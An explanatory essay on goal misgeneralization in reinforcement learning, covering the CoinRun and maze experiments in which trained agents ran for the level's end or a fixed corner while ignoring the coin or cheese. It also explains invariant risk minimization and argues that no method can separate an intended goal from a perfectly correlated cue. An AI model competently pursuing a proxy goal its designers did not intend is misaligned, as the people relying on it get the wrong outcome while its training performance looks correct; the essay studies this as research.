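# Why cross-environment invariance cannot separate an intended goal from a perfectly correlated cue

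## What does it mean for a goal and a cue to coincide throughout training?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. Researchers first demonstrated it in reinforcement learning. It can arise when some feature of the training situations always accompanied the intended goal, because a system that followed the feature would have done as well in training as one that followed the goal. Invariance methods compare several training environments and keep only the relations that hold in all of them. This can rule out a feature that accompanies the goal by accident, but only if the feature and the goal occur separately in at least one of those environments.

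### Agents, rewards and levels

In reinforcement learning, a system called the *agent* learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step it receives an observation, which in a video game is usually the picture on the screen, and takes an action, such as moving right or jumping. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current work a neural network computes it. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that the designer's program calculates from what just happened in the game.

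Training aims to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in one play of the game, with later rewards counting for slightly less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and γ (the discount factor) is a number a little below 1, the return is

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ at 0.999, a reward of 10 adds about 9.5 to the return at step 50 and about 6.1 at step 500, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one. The agent plays many times, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to a higher return become more likely. The designer chooses the reward but never writes a goal into the network, so any goal the finished agent appears to have came from these adjustments.

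A *level* is one generated instance of a game or task. In procedural generation, a program creates each level from a random number, so a designer can have as many different levels as training requires. For invariance methods, an *environment* is a group of levels from one distribution, such as all the levels a generator produces while it keeps some object in a fixed place. Many reinforcement learning papers use the same word for the whole game. *Training* is the period in which rewards change the policy. *Deployment* is the use of the agent after training, often in levels unlike the training levels. Researchers simulate deployment with deliberately altered test levels.

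### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, reaches the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps, and only the coin brings a reward. With the team's baseline network, agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. However, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the coin lay at the far right in both. The test could therefore measure how well agents ran and jumped, but not whether they were heading for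 the coin or just for the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so getting the coin coincided with reaching the end throughout training. For the test, the researchers separated the two by moving the coin to a random reachable place, without further training. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so they earned little reward.

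How often the agent collected the moved coin is poor evidence of whether it was pursuing the coin, because a character that runs from left to right through a level will often bump into the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on the same scale and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues plausibly attribute the 3.63-point difference to the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw the trained agent jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

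Comparing an agent with a less skilled baseline mixes up differences in skill and aim. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agent with a policy that could not see the coin and would run into it only by chance. Even after training with the coin always at the end of the level, their agent missed the moved coin less often than such a policy would. It may therefore have had a weak tendency to move towards the coin alongside a much stronger tendency to move right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found no such tendency towards the coin when they repeated the experiment at DeepMind with another training algorithm and ten random starts. Making the coin invisible to the trained agent hardly changed its reward, which suggests that it had been hitting coins by chance. Both experiments found that the agents ran for the end of the level, but they leave some doubt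 about whether the coin influenced the agents at all.

A second game rules out the possibility that the agent had merely learned to hold down a single key. Langosco and colleagues modified a maze game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The walls differed from one training maze to the next, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the top right corner. No fixed sequence of moves would get it there in every new maze, so the agent could still navigate but was heading for the corner instead of the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the maze as a simpler grid, with the cheese in the top left corner during training, and saw the same failure.

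### What counts as goal misgeneralization

The short definition has changed little since these experiments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still describe an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on inputs unlike those in training. Defining when a neural network has a goal is harder, and two groups have tried to do so precisely.

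Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what a policy does in the new setting. Either it is an "agent", which acts to obtain some reward, or it is a "device", which maps observations to actions without any aim. They calculate how probable the policy's path through the game would be under each explanation, averaging over many possible rewards and many possible devices. By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and its path is more probable under the agent explanation. They tested the definition on paths they had generated in a small grid world. For a path that led directly to where the goal had been in training, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For a path that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route, the probability was 0.0674. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly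 becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun they rely on baselines and on watching the agent play.

Shah and colleagues offer a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little more tuning would make it do the task, and its actual behaviour must fit a different goal. The CoinRun agent easily meets the first condition, since reaching a coin halfway along a level takes the same running and jumping as reaching one at the end. The definition does not require the system to have desires or to represent the goal internally.

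It still makes sense to describe agents as having goals, because their behaviour outside training can be surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find particular coloured shapes in mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects each, many of which the agents had never encountered. One score per object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. The training objective did not require this consistency.

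With the definition in place it is easier to tell goal misgeneralization from two other failures.

A *failure of capability* is the loss of a skill. Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had stood still. This is one reason researchers treat competent pursuit of the wrong goal as the more dangerous failure, because the agent uses its remaining skill to do what the designer didn't want.

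A *badly written reward* is a mistake in what the designer asked for. If CoinRun's designer had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand wall, an agent that ran past the coin would have received full reward, and the reward would have been at fault. In the actual experiment, the designer wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, and the agent that ran past the coin in the test levels scored badly on the same reward it was trained on. According to Shah and colleagues, a badly written reward gives wrong feedback, whereas in goal misgeneralization the feedback is right but fits more than one goal. Checking the reward more carefully would therefore not have prevented the failure.

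### Perfect correlation

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the agent to pursue and what the training reward reinforces, such as collecting the coin in CoinRun or reaching the cheese in the maze. A *cue* is a feature that accompanies the intended goal in training but isn't what the designer wants, such as the end of the level or the corner of the maze. The *proxy goal* is the goal of pursuing the cue. Cues also cause problems for systems that don't pursue goals. Shah and colleagues describe an image classifier that was trained on pictures showing wolves only in snow and then labeled any picture with snow "wolf."

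One intended goal can have several cues. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level can be identified by its direction, its position or the tall wall there, and Langosco and colleagues had to run separate tests to find out which of these cues the parts of their agent had learned to favour.

The goal and the cue are *perfectly correlated* when they occur together in every training level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a level fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. In such a level, an agent that pursues the proxy goal as well as possible loses no reward, so training gives no signal against the proxy goal. In a *distinguishing level*, pursuing the proxy goal earns less of the true reward than pursuing the intended goal. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually creates a distinguishing level, but it may not if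 the cheese still lies on the mouse's way to the corner. CoinRun agents collected coins in passing for the same reason.

Many proxies correlate only imperfectly with the intended goal. In a third game that Langosco and colleagues studied, the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests with them. The training levels held twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Because the correlation was strong but imperfect, training could in principle have supplied evidence against key-collecting as a goal in itself, which it cannot do when the correlation is perfect.

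### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

In every CoinRun training level, the coin lies at a spot beside the right-hand wall. Suppose the program were changed before training to give a reward of 10 for reaching that spot and nothing for the coin. The agent would see the same images, receive the same rewards at the same moments and undergo the same network updates. With the same random numbers, the finished agent would be identical. The training data therefore do not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the spot.

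In symbols, write V_R(π, θ) for the return that a policy π earns in level θ under the intended reward R, and V_P(π, θ) for its return under the proxy reward P. In CoinRun training,

V_R(π, θ) = V_P(π, θ) for every policy π and every training level θ.

Training raises the average return over the training levels. If the goal and the cue give equal returns in each level, their average returns are also equal, however many levels there are. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels, while Shah and colleagues used a pool of about 10⁸. Both agents ran past the coin.

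The argument does not require the two goals to have equal returns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a more general version, which assumes only that the goals make the same policies optimal in every training setting and call for very different behaviour in some setting outside training. An agent that competently pursues the proxy goal everywhere then behaves optimally for the intended goal throughout training, so it passes any standard based only on training performance, but it fails in the setting where the goals call for different behaviour. A training process that guarantees only good performance in training may therefore return this agent. The result shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely, and Langosco and colleagues likewise treat the existence of a proxy as necessary but not sufficient for the failure.

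Variety among levels improves an agent's skill. Agents that see too few levels tend to memorize sequences of moves, and they fail in new levels without pursuing any goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore list a varied training environment among the conditions for goal misgeneralization, since an agent must be broadly competent to pursue the wrong goal capably. Platforms, gaps and monsters that change from level to level teach the agent to cross any level, but not what goal to pursue by crossing it. To influence the goal, the coin's position has to vary. When Langosco and colleagues randomized its position in only 2% of the training levels, their agents missed the coin far less often.

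## How do invariance methods use several training environments?

Researchers usually pool all their training data and look for the solution with the lowest average error. They call this *empirical risk minimization*, where "risk" means average error and "empirical" means measured on the training data. The resulting solution will rely on any feature that helps on average, even one that helps a lot in some of the data and hardly at all in the rest. Invariance methods keep the data from each environment separate, so that differences between environments can show which features are unreliable.

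*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that many later papers have adapted or criticized. Its opening example is a program that labels pictures as cows or camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the program can do well by labelling green landscapes "cow", but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures were taken. Researchers commonly shuffle the examples from all sources together before training, which destroys this evidence.

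### A representation and a predictor on top of it

Invariant risk minimization splits a system into two parts. The *representation*, written Φ, turns the raw input (for example, the pixels of a picture) into features and may leave information out. The *predictor*, written w, turns those features into an answer. The complete system applies Φ and then w, written w∘Φ, and its average error in environment e is Rᵉ(w∘Φ).

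A representation passes the invariance test if the same predictor on top of it is the best one in every training environment. To check this, one could hold the representation fixed, train a separate predictor for each environment and compare the predictors. If the features include the amount of grass in the picture, the best predictor for the 90% country will rely on grass more than the best predictor for the 80% country, so no single predictor is best in both and the representation fails. A representation that keeps only the animal's shape should pass, because cows have the same shape in both countries.

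As a formula, the method is

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all predictors w̄, for every training environment e.

The first line minimizes error and the second imposes the test. Without the test, the method would be ordinary training on the pooled data, but with the test alone, it could choose a representation that discards all of the input, which can pass the test but predicts poorly.

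The problem has two levels, because every constraint in the second line contains a search of its own, and this makes it hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also give a simplified version, called IRMv1. The representation now produces the answer itself, and the predictor shrinks to multiplication by the number 1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

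The slope shows whether the error in environment e would fall if all the answers were scaled up or down a little. It is zero when 1 is the best multiplier in that environment. A system that relies on grass is too confident in one country and not confident enough in the other, so the slopes are not zero and the system incurs a penalty. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. With λ at zero, IRMv1 is the same as ordinary training.

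### Why a causal relation should pass the test

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the link between invariance and causation with a small numerical example. The task is to predict Y. X₁ varies at random, Y equals X₁ plus some noise, and X₂ equals Y plus a small amount of additional noise, so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. Two environments differ only in σ², the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions are as follows.

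| Features used | Environment with σ² = 10 | Environment with σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 · X₁ | 1 · X₁ |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 · X₂ | 0.976 · X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 · X₁ + 0.909 · X₂ | 0.048 · X₁ + 0.952 · X₂ |

Only the prediction from the cause, X₁, is the same in both environments. Ordinary training would still put most of the weight on X₂, because it is the more accurate predictor in both. If a new environment then set X₂ to a huge number regardless of Y, the error would also be huge, while the prediction from X₁ would be as good as before. Minimizing the error in the worst training environment instead of the average error would not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimizing a weighted average of the errors in the training environments, which still favours X₂.

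The general reason is that the process that produces Y from its causes stays the same when something else in the world changes. Y's relation to its effects, or to things that merely accompany it, depends on other processes, which may well change. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all the environments that preserve the average value of Y given its direct causes and keep the noise in Y within a finite range. A predictor is invariant across all of these environments only if it uses the direct causes of Y and nothing else.

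In practice, a designer has only a few environments, and a relation that holds in all of them may fail elsewhere. For linear systems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to every environment if there are enough training environments and they differ enough from one another. The number required grows with the size of the input. They have no such proof for neural networks, although two environments were enough in their main experiment.

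That experiment used Colored MNIST, a dataset built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flipped it at random in 25% of cases. They then coloured each image red or green according to the resulting label, with exceptions in 20% of the images in the first training environment and 10% in the second. Colour therefore predicted the label better than the digit did in training, but in the test environment 90% of the images had the colour that went with the other label. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% in the test.

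Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which a designer would not normally have. The comparison was therefore not entirely fair. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error than ordinary training. However, picking the best network by its training results alone would have produced one that did worse in the test than a constant guess.

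### From predictions to actions

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest at the end of their paper that the episodes of a reinforcement learning agent could serve as environments. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, developed a method for agents from the same principle. The policy π takes the place of the predictor and chooses an action on the basis of the features that Φ supplies. If Vᵉ(π∘Φ) is the average return in environment e (Sonar and colleagues say "domain"), the objective is

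maximize over Φ and π: Σₑ Vᵉ(π∘Φ)

subject to: π maximizes Vᵉ(π̄∘Φ) over all policies π̄, for every training environment e.

Sonar and colleagues say the aim is to find the causes of successful actions. The training environments may differ in any way that doesn't change which actions are best.

A game with a single move shows what the constraint does. The coin is on the left or the right equally often, and the end of the level is always on the same side as the coin. The agent moves left or right, earning 1 if it moves to the coin's side and 0 otherwise. The background is red or blue. Its colour matches the coin's side (red for right, blue for left) in 90% of the levels in environment 1, but in only 30% in environment 2. The average returns are as follows.

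| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour (right on red, left on blue) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Oppose the colour (left on red, right on blue) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Go to the coin's side | 1 | 1 |

Consider a representation that keeps only the colour. A policy that follows the colour with probability q, and otherwise opposes it, earns 0.1 + 0.8q in environment 1 and 0.7 − 0.4q in environment 2. The best policy therefore always follows the colour in environment 1 (q = 1) and always opposes it in environment 2 (q = 0). No policy is best in both, so the constraint rejects colour as a basis for action. Pooling the levels in equal numbers would have hidden this conflict, because the average return would be 0.4 + 0.2q, and an agent that could see only the colour would learn to follow it and earn 0.6.

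The gradient penalty leads to the same result. Let y be +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the system predict y as a·c, where a is a number that it learns. With half the squared error as the measure, the slope at w = 1 is a² − a·r, where r is the average of c·y. This average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 in environment 2. Apart from a = 0, the slope is zero only at a = 0.8 in the first environment and only at a = −0.4 in the second. The one value that satisfies both is a = 0, which means ignoring the colour. For a prediction based on the coin's side, r is 1 in both environments, and a = 1 satisfies both. (So does a prediction based on the end of the level, since it is always on the coin's side.)

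An agent that could see the coin would not need an invariance method to solve this game, because going to the coin gives a reward of 1 and following the colour gives only 0.6 on average. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, prove a general version of this for one-step decisions. Pooling the data is enough if the agent observes everything relevant to the reward and every combination of visible features can occur in each environment. Invariance matters when something relevant is hidden. In their example, a hidden variable affects the reward, and a visible feature rises with that variable in the training environment but falls with it in the test environment. An agent that uses the feature as a stand-in for the hidden variable learns a policy that does harm in the test environment. Colored MNIST is hard for a similar reason. Only the colour gives information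 about which labels the researchers flipped, so ordinary training favours using the colour even if the model can read the digit perfectly.

### One policy for each environment

Sonar and colleagues solve the constrained problem indirectly, using an approach from game theory in which each training environment is a player with its own policy. The agent acts on the average of these policies. Training cycles through the environments, adjusting one environment's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Each adjustment uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the return that the averaged policy earns in that environment. The process reaches an equilibrium when no change to any single environment's policy would raise the return in that environment. Under some technical assumptions, the equilibria are exactly the invariant policies.

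Suppose the agent in the one-move game sees only the colour, and each environment's policy is a probability of following it. Environment 1's turns push its policy towards always following the colour, and environment 2's turns push its policy towards always opposing it. The average of the two policies follows the colour half the time and earns 0.5 in both environments, no better than guessing. If the agent can also see the coin, both policies can settle on going to the coin's side, and then neither environment's return can rise further.

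Sonar and colleagues tested Invariant Policy Optimization on a small grid in which a robot must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The robot trained on 48 levels, half with red keys and half with green ones. The reward for reaching the goal was close to 1 and fell slightly with the time taken. Invariant Policy Optimization and ordinary PPO trained on the pooled levels both earned an average of 0.94 with red and green keys. With grey keys, which neither had encountered in training, PPO averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12 across ten training runs, and Invariant Policy Optimization averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference in averages is smaller than the standard deviation of the PPO runs, so the clearer finding is that Invariant Policy Optimization was more consistent.

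In a second task, a simulated robot learned to open doors whose hinges had friction of 0 or 0.1, and was then tested on doors with friction of up to 1.5. With PPO, the robot learned in three of five runs to push the door with the outside of its hook, which works best when there is little friction. With the invariant method, it learned to hook the handle in all five runs. At the highest friction, it opened 81.0% of the doors with the invariant method, compared with 78.2% with PPO, again with a wide spread between runs.

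These results are modest evidence that the principle carries over to agents, and they concern skill more than goals. The colour of a key is a distraction in these levels, and nothing suggests that the PPO agent was pursuing some other goal when it met a grey key. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) studied agents that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. They found that simply adding the IRMv1 penalty to existing imitation methods was generally not good enough. The penalty does not account for how each action changes the situations the agent meets next, so they designed a separate method.

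### The unwanted relation has to vary

All of these methods assume that the relation between the unwanted feature and the right answer differs between training environments. In the one-move game, the colour matched the coin's side in 90% of the levels in one environment and 30% in the other. If it had matched in 90% of the levels in both, following the colour would have been the best use of it in both, and a representation that kept only the colour would have passed the test. The methods would still have chosen a representation that kept the coin over this one, but only because keeping the coin earned more reward.

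The papers state the assumption in different ways. Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting a large dataset into two random halves does not produce useful environments, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable may produce differences, but may also destroy the relation the designer wanted to keep. Saengkyongam and colleagues remark that a method cannot distinguish invariant features from others if the environments are identical. Bica and colleagues require each training environment to change some feature that does not cause the expert's actions.

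Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this assumption on text classifiers by building environments that satisfy it. In one set-up, they inserted a marker word throughout each text. The marker agreed with the correct label in 70% of the texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and it always disagreed in the test. They also flipped 20% of the labels, so that the real content of the text was an imperfect guide. On the task of telling helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, ordinary training scored 11.7% in the test and IRMv1 scored 67.2%. Across three datasets, with three ways of creating a misleading feature on each, IRMv1 beat ordinary training in the test in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. However, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on texts like those in training, where the misleading feature was still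 useful.

When there was no difference between the two training environments, IRMv1 did no better than ordinary training, as expected. Even a small difference was often enough for it to begin discarding the misleading feature, though results tended to improve as the difference grew.

Grunenwald and colleagues obtained similar results with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a collection of biographies. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, and reversed the pattern in the test set. The method raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.35% to 78.78%. It was less successful when they added real actors' names to film reviews as misleading signs of a good or bad review. A moderate penalty raised test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten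 times as heavy made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy to 70.4%.

These experiments support the principle under favourable conditions. The researchers knew which feature was misleading, arranged the environments to expose it, and trained only the last layer of a small language model. According to their review of earlier work, invariant risk minimization helped little when researchers used existing genres of text as environments, and more when they constructed environments that differed in a known bias. A designer therefore does not have to label the misleading feature in each example, but does need a way to divide the data so that the feature's usefulness varies between environments.

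Invariant risk minimization can also fail when the unwanted relation does vary, sometimes because of the method rather than a lack of information in the data. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that changes with the environment. In the linear case, the method finds the right solution only if there are more environments than changing features. Otherwise, some mixture of the changing features looks stable in every training environment, and adding environments fixes this. For non-linear systems, the paper constructs a predictor that uses only the stable features on almost all of the training data, and so incurs almost no penalty, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on data far from the training environments. Kamath and colleagues showed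 that IRMv1, the simplified version of the method, can fail even when Colored MNIST is reduced to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit disagreed with the label in 10% of cases everywhere, while the colour disagreed in 20% and 25% of cases in training and 90% in the test. The full two-level method had a test loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28, and IRMv1 with a very heavy penalty 0.38. The IRMv1 penalty depends only on whether rescaling the predictor's outputs would help, and a predictor that uses colour can satisfy this condition in every environment. Adding more environments in which the colour disagreed in fewer than 28% of cases did not help IRMv1, although any two different environments were enough for the full method to exclude colour.

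## Why can no invariance method choose when the coin is always at the end of the level?

Invariance methods discard a feature when its relation to the right answer differs between environments. Langosco and colleagues suggested that looking for invariant predictors "across diverse training environments" might reduce goal misgeneralization by helping a model learn the true cause of its reward. Their own training levels lacked this diversity, since the coin was always beside the right-hand wall and the cheese was always in the same corner. They describe the relation between situation and reward in these games as underspecified, and conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable if the agent's *inductive biases* do not match the intended behaviour. An inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training procedure to prefer some solutions among those that fit the training data equally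 well. Adding an invariance constraint does not change this conclusion, because the intended goal and the proxy goal both satisfy the constraint.

### A tie in the one-move game

In the one-move game from the previous section, the agent earns 1 for moving to the coin's side. The constraint rules out the background colour because its link to that side differs between the two environments. The end of the level, however, is on the coin's side in every level of both environments. The average returns are as follows.

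| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test levels with the coin opposite the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin's side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to the end's side | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both policies pass the invariance test. If the representation keeps only the coin's side, moving to that side is the best policy in both environments. The same is true if it keeps only the end's side. The returns add up to 2 in either case, which is the maximum, so the objective does not favour either feature. As the previous section noted, a = 1 makes the gradient penalty 0 in both environments for either feature. It also gives no error, so the IRMv1 total is 0 for both features, whatever the penalty weight λ.

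The invariance constraint adds nothing to ordinary training here. Going to the coin's side is the best policy in every environment, so a policy can maximize the average return over the pooled levels only if it maximizes the return in each environment. Any policy that is best on the pooled data therefore passes the invariance test. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point in the dialogue that closes their paper. When some predictor makes no errors at all, driving the training error to zero already leads towards invariance, but only for the kinds of input that occur in training.

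A real agent sees the whole screen, so its representation will probably hold both features. Sonar and colleagues passed all the features on to the policy in their key and door experiments, because updating the representation had brought no significant benefit in an earlier test. The policy then has to learn which features to ignore. In the one-move game, such a policy needs an answer for levels where the coin and the end are on the same side and for levels where they are on opposite sides. Training contains no levels of the second kind, so the policy's answer for them doesn't affect the return in either environment. The invariance constraint doesn't restrict that answer, because with the usual error measures it requires only that each feature value has the same average right answer in all the environments where that value occurs.

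Let k be +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let m describe the end of the level in the same way. The agent predicts the correct answer, y, as a·k + b·m. In training, k and m both equal y, so the prediction is (a + b)·y, and the error is zero whenever a + b = 1. In the test, m = −k, so the prediction is (a − b)·k, and the agent goes to the coin if a > b and to the end if b > a. Training fixes a + b but not a − b, which determines the behaviour in the test. For example, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have zero error and zero penalty in training, but in the test the first pair sends the agent to the coin and the second sends it to the end of the level.

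### One trained agent for two designers

The tie does not depend on this game or on a particular method. Two designers could use the same level generator, group the levels into the same environments and run the same training algorithm, but reward different goals. One wants the agent to collect the coin and gives a reward of 10 for doing so. The other wants the agent to reach the end of the level and gives a reward of 10 for reaching the spot beside the wall. The coin lies on that spot in every training level, so any behavior in training earns the same reward from both designers.

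Suppose that both training runs use the same random numbers. As noted in the opening section, rewarding the agent for reaching the spot instead of the coin would then leave CoinRun's finished agent unchanged. The same holds for any algorithm whose every choice depends only on the random numbers and on what has happened so far, because the two runs start out identical and nothing makes them diverge. If the runs use different random numbers, the finished agents may differ, but each possible agent has the same probability of coming out of either designer's run.

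Now let both designers test their agents on levels that allow only one of them to succeed. The coin lies halfway along the level, and the level ends as soon as the agent touches the coin or reaches the spot beside the wall. Write p for the probability that an agent trained in this way ends the level at the coin, and q for the probability that it ends the level at the wall. No agent can do both in the same level, so

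p + q ≤ 1.

Both designers get the same agents, so p is the success rate for the designer who wants the coin and q is the rate for the designer who wants the end. An algorithm that succeeds for one of them in 95% of test levels can succeed for the other in at most 5%. The average over the two designers therefore cannot exceed 50%, which is no better than picking one of the two goals at random. If training leaves m goals open and an agent can achieve only one of them in each test level, the same argument limits the average to 1/m.

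Invariant risk minimization, IRMv1 and the game between environments that Sonar and colleagues use are all training algorithms in this sense. They calculate their representations, penalties and averaged policies from the observations, rewards and environment labels, which are the same for both designers. The argument also covers methods not yet invented, and it holds even with unlimited data and computing power. It stops applying once the algorithm receives something that differs between the designers, such as a written instruction or a score on test levels with moved coins. Choosing the penalty weight by accuracy in the test environment, as Arjovsky and colleagues partly did for Colored MNIST, would provide such information.

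The bound does not imply that the agent will run for the end of the level. A network that responds more readily to small objects than to places might go to the coin every time, which would satisfy the designer who wanted the coin. The same algorithm would then fail every time for the designer who wanted the end of the level. The first designer's success would come from the network's inductive bias, not from the invariance constraint.

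A few exceptions in training may not help much. Let δ be the probability that a training run contains at least one event for which the designers give different rewards. The two runs can differ only if such an event occurs, so the bound becomes p + q ≤ 1 + δ. If each level had a one-in-a-million chance of a moved coin, a run of 100,000 levels would include at least one such level with a probability of about 9.5%, and the two success rates could add up to at most 1.095. This bound applies to any algorithm, and an actual algorithm may need many more exceptions before they affect what it learns.

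### Strong and weak coincidence

The proof assumes that the agent earns the same reward under both goals whatever it does in training, which can be called a strong coincidence. A coincidence is weak if the same policies are best for both goals in every training level, but some worse policy would earn different rewards under the two goals.

A change to CoinRun turns the strong coincidence into a weak one. Suppose the program removes the coin at step 200 in a random half of the levels, and a level ends when the agent reaches the spot beside the wall. A skilled agent that gets there by step 50 always finds the coin, while a clumsy agent that arrives at step 300 finds it only half the time. With a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the average returns are as follows.

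| Arrival at the end | Return if the designer pays for the coin | Return if the designer pays for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Step 300 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

If the program never removed the coin, the late arrival would earn 7.4 from both designers, and the agent could not find out what they were rewarding. When the program removes the coin, the two designers' training data differ, so the two-designer proof no longer applies and an algorithm could in principle learn the difference.

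Running straight to the end is the best policy for both goals in every level. An agent that does this because it wants to reach the end loses no reward, so training never penalises it for having the wrong goal. The invariance constraint doesn't exclude this agent either, because it only checks whether a policy is the best one in each environment. A weak coincidence therefore defeats every criterion that depends only on the finished policy's return in training, whereas a strong one defeats every algorithm. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes only a weak coincidence, so its result concerns criteria based on training performance.

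### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Researchers met the same problem earlier in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where the learner watches an agent and tries to infer the reward it is pursuing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the reward may remain ambiguous. One is *representational unidentifiability*, where different rewards express the same incentives. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent whose reward is the same everywhere may do anything, so its behaviour can never rule out a constant reward. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it does little harm.

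*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour somewhere else. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a small grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Watching the agent for longer in the same grid cannot distinguish these possibilities, but moving the walls can. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, it shows that the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

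Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel between inverse reinforcement learning and their own experiments. They write that goal misgeneralization can result from experimental unidentifiability, when an agent meets the situations that distinguish the two goals only in the test. An observer in inverse reinforcement learning sees only the best behaviour, so a weak coincidence is enough to leave the observer in doubt. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning also sees what rewards its mistakes bring, so complete ambiguity requires a strong coincidence.

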